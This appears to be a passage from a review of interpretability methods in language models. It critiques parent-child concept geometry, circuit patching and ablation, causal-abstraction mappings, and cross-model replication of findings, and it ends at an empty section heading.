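Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. They kept the 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. For each category, they used linear discriminant analysis to look for a direction along which its words lie far from the vocabulary's average but close to each other. They then represented the category as a vector in that direction, with a length equal to the words' average projection onto it.

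This method works only for concepts that a single token can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method cannot handle "Babe Ruth is a baseball player".

In one test, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The remaining 30% averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors so that each word received another word's, the held-out words also fell to about 0. The category vectors therefore generalize to words not used to estimate them.

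The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was also close to zero throughout the noun hierarchy. LLaMA-3-8B gave much the same results.

Park and colleagues also added the plant-to-animal vector to the final vector. This raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. Because they added the vector after the last layer, no later layer processes it. The change in relative score is the added vector's dot product with the difference between the two words' vectors, whatever the text. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry again and doesn't provide independent causal evidence.

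### Invented categories and untrained matrices

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with invented categories. One contained about a hundred unrelated words, including "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The resulting plots looked like those for animals. In a plot of emotion words, joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, although the two are opposites.

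Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) extended this critique in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding matrices and concluded that the original results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces". Part of their explanation is that random vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

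High dimension alone cannot explain the result, however, because the parent appears in both vectors that Park and colleagues compare. If a child and its parent were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector would be −0.71. It is zero instead because the word sets are nested.

### Why nested sets give zero

Suppose three tokens have perpendicular vectors *a*, *b* and *c* of length one. Let the parent concept contain all three and the child only the first, and represent each concept by the average of its tokens. The parent is then (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and the child is *a*, so

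- child · parent = 1/3
- parent · parent = (1 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1/3
- (child − parent) · parent = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The tokens could be unrelated, such as "dog", "sandwich" and "France". With *n* tokens in the parent and any number of them in the child, both dot products equal 1/*n*, so their difference is always zero. This depends on using averages. With sums, the last line would be 1 − 3 = −2. Park and colleagues give a version of this argument in an appendix, where they note that their own estimates resemble averages.

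The word vectors don't even have to be perpendicular. The parent vector's dot product with itself is the average dot product between the parent's words and the parent vector. The child vector's dot product with the parent vector is the same average taken over only the child's words. The two are equal whenever the child's words project onto the parent vector as far, on average, as the parent's words do. A random subset of the parent's words will meet this condition, apart from sampling error.

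The original papers also represent a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, as the corners of a simplex (here, a triangle). Three invented categories would form a triangle too, because any three points not on one line do. The informative prediction is that each category's words gather near its corner.

### How the choice of baseline decides the verdict

An obvious baseline replaces the true parent with a randomly chosen concept. In the toy example, we can do this by keeping the parent (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 and using a fourth perpendicular token *d* as the child. The dot product changes from zero to −1/3, and the cosine from zero to −0.5. The test therefore distinguishes true parents from random ones even though the tokens have no meaningful relation to each other.

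Park and colleagues ran this comparison in Gemma and found that random parents gave cosines far from zero. They took this as evidence that high dimension alone did not explain the orthogonality. But a random parent removes both the nesting and the meaning, so the comparison cannot show which of the two mattered.

Kiho Park replied to the critics in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, agreeing that the original experiments had lacked sufficient baselines and pointing to a revised version with more. One added baseline shuffles the unembedding rows, which keeps the nesting but destroys the meaning. With all the words included, the shuffled rows also gave zero, so Park and colleagues weakened the nesting by estimating each concept's vector from an independently chosen 70% of its words.

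| Comparison in Gemma-2B | Word sets nested | Meaning intact | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| True parent, all words | Yes | Yes | Near 0 |
| Random parent | No | Yes | Far from 0 |
| Shuffled rows, all words | Yes | No | Near 0 |
| True parent, separate 70% samples | Partly | Yes | Near 0 |
| Shuffled rows, separate 70% samples | Partly | No | Around −0.2 |

The toy model explains the last row. On average, 30% of the words in the child's sample are missing from the parent's. If the parent's sample has *n* perpendicular tokens, the child's dot product with the parent falls to 0.7/*n*, while the parent's dot product with itself stays at 1/*n*. For a parent with three times as many words as the child, the cosine is −0.19. This loss doesn't occur with real words because an animal word missing from the parent's sample still projects onto the "animal" vector. An untrained matrix should behave like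 the shuffled rows, so the revised test also addresses that objection.

The critics were therefore right about the first version of the test, but nesting does not explain the revised result, as Park and colleagues argue. Still, that result supports a narrower claim than the theorem suggests. A near-zero cosine requires only that unseen words of a category project onto the category's vector, which was already clear from the held-out words. By the same reasoning, a random third of the animal words should also pass the test as a "child" of "animal", although it corresponds to no concept. Park and colleagues did not include this control, and without it the near-zero cosine is no evidence that the model represents mammals as a natural subdivision of animals.

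Park also disputed the example of joy and sadness, because the plot had used a vector for sadness and one for emotions in general but none for joy. With vectors estimated for both joy and sadness, the cosine between them was 0.22. The post also reports Park and colleagues' argument that the causal inner product need not make joy and sadness opposites, because some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely. The post still expresses concern about steering, since moving away from sadness would then not move the model towards joy.

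### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the geometry is real but derive it from the statistics of text. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. In English Wikipedia, they measured how much more often two words occur together than expected from their separate frequencies. This excess fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps *s* between the words in the hierarchy, as 1.967 · e^(−1.235*s*).

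Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, learns vectors whose dot products approximate such a measure. Take the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", where two animals or two plants are two steps apart and an animal and a plant are four. The fitted curve gives a dot product of 1.967 for each word with itself, 0.166 at two steps and 0.014 at four. The strength of a pattern across the four words is its eigenvalue in this table of dot products:

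- All four words alike: 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014 = 2.161
- Animals against plants: 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105
- Bird against fish: 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801

The broad division is stronger than the finer one. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds in any full binary tree if the excess is positive and falls with distance.

They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, comparing the predicted leading patterns with those in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembedding matrix. Both matched the prediction better than two shuffled baselines did. The stricter baseline kept the same 15 vectors, and therefore the similarities between them, but assigned the vectors to different places in the tree. The test is more demanding than the parent-child cosine because it does not average nested sets and random vectors would fail it. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B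 and Llama-3.2-1B, the match was much weaker but still better than the baselines.

Nava and Wyart also built artificial word vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' test to them, including the separate 70% samples. The parent-child cosines again clustered near zero, though with more spread than in Gemma. Since no language model had produced these vectors, Nava and Wyart conclude that the pattern is not necessarily evidence of a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

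This doesn't refute the theorem. Park and colleagues say they are not trying to explain why concept vectors exist, and co-occurrence could be why training produces them. But the cosine test cannot distinguish a model whose computations depend on this geometry from one that has only learned which words appear together.

### Separate texts for parent and child

Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, applied the same estimator to sets of texts that were not nested. Each concept had its own collection of 35 to 90 short texts, and texts about groups did not count as texts about monoids, even though every group is a monoid. The vectors came from activations at the last token of each text in R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, two reasoning models that DeepSeek built on Qwen.

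The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for unrelated concepts. If the parent and child vectors have equal length and the cosine between them is ρ, this value should be −√((1 − ρ)/2), or −0.71 when they are perpendicular. With equal lengths, the measured values correspond to a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.10 for true parents and 0.02 for unrelated concepts. In these coordinates, a concept was hardly more similar to its parent than to an unrelated concept.

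Vector lengths help explain why this result differs so much from Gemma's. A child-minus-parent difference can be perpendicular to the parent only if the child's vector is longer than the parent's, or identical to it. Averaging nested sets of words automatically makes the child's vector longer. In the toy example, the child has length 1 and the parent 0.58. Averages over separate collections of similar size have no such tendency.

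Gangloff's study also differs from the original in measuring activations inside the model, to which the theorem does not apply, and in using concepts whose names span several tokens. With at most 90 texts per concept and thousands of dimensions, noise would also make the estimated vectors closer to perpendicular. The negative result is therefore evidence against extending the relation to internal activations, but not against the original claim about unembedding rows.

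The choice of estimator makes a large difference. When Gangloff used plain averages, centred but not whitened, a concept's texts projected onto its parent's vector 0.72 to 0.85 times as far as the parent's own texts did. The predicted ratio is 1, so these vectors came much closer to the prediction.

The plain averages reflected how close two concepts were, not which one included the other. In R1-Qwen-7B, the ratio was 0.42 for ancestors three steps away and 0.37 for unrelated concepts at the same distance. Across all such comparisons in four models, ancestors scored higher 49% to 55% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Simple word counts from the same texts gave the same pattern. The pattern agrees with Nava and Wyart's model, in which only the distance between two words matters.

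*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result in a much larger set of 25 vision models and 19 language models, including members of the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The child-minus-parent difference was almost perpendicular to the parent at every layer, and the average cosine between child and parent was 0.72.

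These two figures imply that the child vectors were about 1.4 times as long as the parent vectors. Shang and colleagues represent each concept by the average of its members, so if a parent's members include its children's, that overlap could explain the difference in length. They also found that, for two children of the same parent, the differences between child and parent vectors had a cosine of about −0.30. If a parent is the plain average of four equally distinct children, the four differences sum to zero, so their average cosine is −0.33.

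Shang and colleagues used randomly initialized networks as a baseline for another claim, that different models agree on the direction from one input to another. This agreement was near zero in random networks and substantial in trained ones. Another of their measures scored between 0.87 and 0.96 in all conditions, including random networks, so they treat it as a control, not as evidence of learning. They don't report a comparison with random networks for the parent-child geometry in their main text, so nesting could still explain that geometry.

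### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A similar problem affects sparse autoencoders. Researchers often judge the features an autoencoder finds by having a language model write a short explanation of each feature from the texts that activate it, then scoring how well the explanation predicts the feature's activity on other texts. A high average score is supposed to show that the autoencoder has found concepts used by the model being studied.

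In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions of them with randomly initialized weights. In many settings, the autoencoders for the random models had similar explanation scores to those for the trained models and reconstructed activations about as accurately.

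A likely reason is that a random network still receives real text. Each token enters with its own vector, and random layers scramble that vector without erasing it. A feature that responds only to the token "dog" is easy to explain and may score well, but the score reflects a regularity in the text, since the untrained network has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomized ones and measuring how abstract features are. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. An abstract feature, such as one that responds to "dog", "chien" and a description of barking, would be harder to obtain from a random network than one that responds to a single token.

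### When agreement between families adds nothing

Park and colleagues found the predicted orthogonality in both Gemma and LLaMA-3. In the test that used all the words, this agreement doesn't support the theory, because nested averages would have produced a value near zero in either model, and in an untrained one. If a result is equally likely whether or not a theory is true, observing it leaves the odds on the theory unchanged, no matter how many families show it. By contrast, if a false theory would pass a test in only one family out of five and a true one would always pass, two independent successes would multiply the odds by 25.

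Separate samples, shuffled trees and random networks make a test more like the second kind if researchers run them in every family. Even then, successes in Gemma, Llama and Qwen may not be independent. Developers train all three on similar text, so their agreement could reflect which words occur together in that text. Word2vec shows the same coarse-to-fine geometry, although it has no attention heads or layers.

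## Experiments that intervene on a single model

Measurements of geometry, such as those of concept hierarchies, don't show what a model uses to compute its output. To find out, researchers change internal values, usually in one model at first, and measure the effect on the output.

The results of intervening on one model limit what anyone can claim about other models. Suppose a researcher reports a circuit in GPT-2 that determines who "she" refers to. Removing the circuit should hurt performance on this task more than removing other parts of the network of the same size. The researcher's description of the circuit should also hold for texts that weren't used to find it. Finally, a wrong circuit should be unlikely to pass these tests. If ten incompatible circuits in GPT-2 would all have passed, it is unclear which one to look for in Llama.

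### Patching and ablation

Many circuit studies use a task called indirect object identification, in which a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". Activation patching also needs a corrupted text with a different answer. For example, changing the second sentence to "Juana gave it to" makes the answer "Kristi".

As an invented example, let the measure be the score of "Juana" minus the score of "Kristi", and suppose it is 3 on the original text and −2 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted text but replaces the output of one attention head with its output on the original. If the measure rises to −1, the normalized effect is

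(−1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 1/5 = 0.2

A score of 0 means the head has no effect, and 1 means it fully restores the difference between the two runs. A head that restores a fifth of the difference scores 0.2. Busigin and Pinter's 17% for a head in Llama 2 7B is a score of this kind.

Patching can also put the corrupted value into the original run, and the two directions can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the name on its own, restoring one of them in the corrupted run gives a score of 1, but corrupting one in the original run changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one has no effect and corrupting one makes the answer wrong. An experiment in only one direction can make a dispensable head look essential or miss an essential one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues,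 2026) therefore endorses testing both directions.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts. Removing almost anything damages a network, so the experiment needs a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare a circuit with randomly chosen components of the same number and type:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

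If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 72% without the random set and 27% without the circuit, the score is 45/90, or 0.5.

A high score in either kind of experiment shows that the components matter for the tested inputs under the chosen kind of replacement. Other components could still do the same job. The circuit might be incomplete, or it might matter just as much for unrelated tasks.

### Circuits shared by unrelated tasks

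Li and Subramani tested how task-specific circuits are in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks by importance and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit. Patching each component separately would have been too slow, so they used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, which score all components at once. A task's circuit contained the components found in at least half of the example circuits. They then repeated the procedure with individual feed-forward neurons.

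| Measure | Heads and blocks: EAP-IG | Heads and blocks: RelP | Neurons: EAP-IG | Neurons: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent from one example to the next. Chance can't explain this, because a randomly chosen component would appear in about a tenth of the examples' circuits, and almost never in half of them. For most tasks, ablating the circuit also did more damage than ablating a random set of components, although the difference was small for Boolean logic. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits, by contrast, were fairly specific to their tasks,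 but few of the same neurons recurred across examples.

The size of the units explains part of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has only 234 heads and blocks, 26 of which are feed-forward blocks. A circuit with a tenth of these components has about 23, and feed-forward blocks made up more than 90% of the Gemma circuits found with EAP-IG, or about 21 per circuit. Any two sets of 21 blocks out of 26 must share at least 16, whatever the tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits had 17 components in common, of which 14 were feed-forward blocks and one was an attention head with an attention sink.

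Li and Subramani did find some task-specific structure. They kept only components that occurred in every example's circuit, then ablated those that belonged to addition but not to the compared task. This removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. No other task showed such a clear contrast.

These results weaken the common inference that tasks using many of the same components share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues had found that two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, indirect object identification and naming the colours of objects, share 78% of their attention heads. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so overlap between related tasks is informative only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated ones. The two studies are not exactly comparable, because Merullo and colleagues counted heads and most of the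 components shared in Llama were feed-forward blocks.

Changing the ranking method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A difference between published circuits in Llama and Qwen could therefore come entirely from the methods used to find them.

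### Many explanations of one small network

A circuit shows where a computation takes place, but researchers usually also want to know which algorithm the circuit carries out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

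A network could compute XOR in more than one natural way. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accept either. Both methods give the right answer on all four possible inputs, but their intermediate steps differ.

Méloux and colleagues removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

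Starting from an algorithm did not yield a unique explanation. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could carry each one's intermediate values. A match counted only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations in the network gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In their larger experiment, on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

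These totals overstate how many substantially different explanations exist. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection, and with only two binary inputs, a label has to match only a few distinct values of a neuron. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to about four gates. The perfect matches for both algorithms are harder to dismiss, because a researcher who had tried only one algorithm would have reported complete success.

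None of these networks was a transformer, and large language models process far more varied inputs, which constrain an explanation more. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show that it does. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

### Mappings that fit any network

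To match an algorithm to a large model, researchers must map the algorithm's variables to the model's activations. In the theory of causal abstraction, the match is exact when every allowed intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network.

In the sentence about Juana and Kristi, a simple algorithm could use a variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then output the other person's name. To test whether the network implements this algorithm, a researcher takes a sentence where the second person is the giver and replaces the variable's value with its value from a sentence where the first person is the giver. This changes the algorithm's answer from "Juana" to "Kristi". The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the network by using the mapping to convert an activation into new coordinates, replacing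 the coordinates assigned to the variable with those from the other sentence, and converting the result back. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test excludes almost nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorem assumes that:

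- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer;
- some activation at each layer leads to each possible answer;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task matches any network that solves it. This is because the input can still be determined from the activation, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can act as a lookup table. For each intervention, the table can pair the inputs involved with an activation that leads to the required answer. The match then reflects what the mapping stores instead of how the network solves the task.

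Their experiments with Pythia models show that training can find such mappings in practice. A flexible nonlinear mapping reached 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in randomly initialized models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. A linear mapping's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

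The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that anyone can learn it from examples. In a smaller network that compared pairs of vectors, the nonlinear mapping's accuracy stayed at about 50% for one algorithm. It reached 99% on its training examples only when Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, which suggests that it was memorizing them. The near-perfect mappings for Pythia similarly failed when the training and test sentences contained different names.

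### Simplified stand-ins on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often explain a model by replacing part of it with something simpler and checking that the outputs stay the same. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such replacements remain accurate on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten levels deep. They then compressed the second layer's queries and keys, keeping only the directions along which these varied most in the training data.

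With just four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The compression had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer differences that the original needed.

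The version with hardmax attention erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original model on familiar and new patterns, but was slightly more accurate on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Anyone who relied on the hardmax version would have expected the original model to generalize better than it did.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified a head that behaved like an induction head, the model kept 75% of its correct predictions of repeated names in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no clear gap, so the effect depends on how the new code differs from the training code. The models were small, but the result applies to the common practice of testing a simplified account only on familiar text.

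Sparse autoencoders are also stand-ins, because researchers read their features in place of the model's own activations. Transcoders stand in for feed-forward blocks, whose outputs they learn to reproduce. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. They used models from five families: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained. When they replaced one word with a synonym, about 8 to 17 of the 20 features remained at the worst-affected layer, depending on the model and the stand-in. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, about 2 to 11 remained.

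A stand-in may be accurate even if its features change, because the rewording may have changed the model's own computation. GPT-2's next-token prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. Ladner and Althoff therefore also adapted software for proving properties of neural networks to find an upper limit on a stand-in's error. The limit holds across a whole region of activations that includes those of the reworded sentences, whereas ordinary tests cover only the sentences tried.

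In GPT-2, the error grew towards the later layers. Retraining one layer's autoencoder for this test lowered the proven limit on the error by about 90%, but only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features were certain to survive rewording. The method handles one layer at a time and does not yet cover a complete language model. It also doesn't prove that accurate stand-ins are impossible. It is useful for generalization because it replaces "accurate on these texts" with a stated range of inputs and a maximum error, which researchers could compare between models.

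### Claims that go beyond the method

Papers do not always describe these experiments in terms that match what the experiments can establish. Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers on a three-level scale that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for causal questions:

- Association: an activation predicts a behaviour. Linear probes give this kind of evidence.
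- Intervention: changing the activation changes the behaviour, on average, over the tested inputs. Patching, ablation and steering give this kind of evidence.
- Counterfactual: for a particular input, the output would have been different if the activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues also placed claims of necessity and uniqueness at this level.

Each claim received one grade for its method and another for its wording. "Ablating these heads degrades performance" is an interventional claim. "This is the circuit" is a counterfactual claim, one level higher, because it implies that no other circuit performs the task. A patching result described as "the circuit" therefore has a method grade one level below its wording grade, and for a probe result described as "the model encodes deception" the gap is two levels.

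The wording claimed more than the method supported in 53.5% of claims, by one level in 41.1% of all claims and by two levels in 12.4%. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%. The overall rate falls to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as naming conventions and claims with no other fault are no longer counted.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main grades with human oversight, and people checked 43 claims against the original papers. Seven language models then graded all the claims again. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.66 for methods and 0.56 for wording. The wording grades therefore missed the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The proportion of claims graded as excessive ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the grader, so "roughly half" is a loose estimate.

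The grading rules are also debatable. They treat "encodes" as counterfactual language, but the paper's own checklist for researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. Many authors use the word to mean only that a probe can read Y from X. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the rate as a measure of how many findings are wrong, and one of their examples of inflated language concerns a result that several groups have replicated. The audit supports the more limited conclusion that a reader can't infer from words such as "encodes" or "the mechanism" which experiment a paper carried out. This complicates comparisons across families, because one paper may have patched Llama while another only probed Qwen.

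### Restricted hypotheses and held-out tests

A claim that two model families use the same algorithm is about the mechanism, so when more than one explanation fits, it matters which is right. This may not matter to someone who only wants to control one model. Méloux and colleagues point out that a practical user can work with either of two explanations if both predict what the model will do and how to change it.

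In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that a claim about which algorithm a network implements makes sense only relative to a set of allowed mappings. They argue that the choice of mappings should depend on what the explanation is for, particularly prediction and generalization. They describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, both "same" or both "different". The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. No grouping of individual neurons matched this algorithm, but rotating the coordinates of one layer revealed a match. A match found by rotation is much more informative than one found with an unrestricted mapping, because a rotation cannot act as an unlimited lookup table.

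A linear restriction constrains the mapping less in a wider model. A rotation in 16 dimensions, the width of the small network that Sutter and colleagues studied, has 120 adjustable angles. In the 1,024 dimensions of Pythia-410M, it has more than 500,000, although many of them don't affect a given test. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the mapping had itself learned part of the task. A linear restriction can also rule out the correct mapping, as it would for the onion codes in small recurrent networks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable nonlinearly, but most searches have used linear methods.

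Held-out tests can also rule out mappings that have memorized combinations of familiar names, because these will fail on new names, as the nonlinear mappings for Pythia did. The tests can't distinguish two algorithms that also make the same predictions on the new inputs, so the researcher has to choose inputs or interventions on which the rival explanations disagree.

An algorithm that matches a network imperfectly can be a better basis for prediction than one that matches it exactly. Suppose a network compares objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as identical. An algorithm with that exception built in describes the network exactly. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm without the exception may still predict more, even though it mispredicts the network on that pair. It is also the better candidate for another model, since there is no reason to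 expect the same mistake there.

For indirect object identification, a researcher could fix the algorithm, allow only linear mappings, and fit the mapping on one set of names. The researcher would then predict high interchange accuracy on new names, but low accuracy in an untrained copy of the model and for a rival algorithm with different intermediate steps. Because Qwen and the first model have no shared coordinates, it would be legitimate to fit a new mapping in Qwen as long as the algorithm, the class of mappings and the required accuracy stayed the same.

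## Repeating findings across training seeds, sizes and families

Researchers who find an algorithm in one model can look for it in a copy trained from a different random seed, in a larger model of the same family, or in another developer's model. Each comparison changes more than the one before. They also have to decide beforehand what would count as finding the same mechanism.

### Five ways in which mechanisms can match

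Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* uses an invented finding to show that some details of a finding cannot carry over to another model. In the example, heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M link adjectives to the nouns they describe. The head numbers are arbitrary because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the sum. The layer number does carry information because the layers run in order.

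Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which two models' mechanisms can correspond:

| Axis | What would match in the two models |
|---|---|
| Function | Removing the heads changes behaviour in the same way |
| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or equally far through the network |
| Timing | The heads appear after a similar amount of training |
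| Relations | The heads read from and feed the same kinds of component |
| Configuration | The heads' weights lie in a similar region of weight space |

Of the five axes, Trott considers only function strictly necessary. Induction heads match on the first four across many models, and Trott knows of no test of the fifth. Keeping the axes separate shows which parts of a finding repeat and which don't. In Busigin and Pinter's twelve models, for example, the two stages of word reassembly matched in function and order, but their depth varied with the type of position encoding.

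### Nine seeds at each of four sizes

Trott used previous-token heads, which attend from each token to the one before it, to test timing and position. An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The test covered 36 training runs of Pythia, with nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through 16 saved copies of the model from each run and calculated each head's average attention to the preceding token. Trott then used the head with the highest average to represent the model.

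At every size, this score began to climb between about steps 512 and 2,000 of 143,000. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variance. The positions of the strongest heads were less consistent. In the six-layer Pythia-14M, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and positions agreed less well between sizes.

The agreement on timing is impressive but coarse. The next checkpoint after step 512 is from step 1,000, so runs whose heads appeared a few hundred steps apart could look the same. All the models processed about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the experiment cannot show whether the heads appear after a certain number of updates or a certain amount of text. Testing a family trained with a different batch size could separate the two.

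Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and reached higher peak scores. The peaks may be higher partly because larger models have more heads. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the highest of 384 scores will tend to beat the highest of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what happens when they are removed, so the study does not test the functional axis.

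If two seeds of one recipe can differ in position by one layer out of six, a difference of that size between Llama and Qwen is not evidence that the families differ.

### From 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each training checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

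Individual heads changed function during training, while performance on the tasks stayed stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. A head in layer 5 that turned items such as "11" into their successors lost this function late in training, just as the same function grew stronger in a layer 11 head.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had also changed by dividing indirect object identification into three steps. First, some heads detect the repeated name. Second, other heads use that information to direct attention away from it. Third, one group of heads copies the remaining name and another lowers the score of the repeated one. For each step, the researchers measured the effect of disabling the expected heads, then divided it by the effect of disabling every head that could have contributed.

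The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task. In models from 160 million parameters upwards, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and for over 70% in the last step. These shares did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. The design suits a claim about an algorithm because it fixes the steps without fixing which heads carry them out.

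Some details changed with size. The larger models had heads that specialize in detecting duplicate tokens, but Pythia-160M had none. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with a correlation between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Someone who studied only the smallest model could therefore have predicted the main steps in the largest, but not how many components carry them out.

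All Pythia sizes share an architecture and a training set, and Tigges and colleagues say they cannot tell whether their results extend beyond the family. The shared training text may explain some of the consistency, since a given pattern appears equally often in the training of every size. Pythia also differs from the published GPT-2 circuit in at least one way. Both families have heads that suppress names mentioned earlier, but these heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 and of the wrong name in Pythia.

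### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

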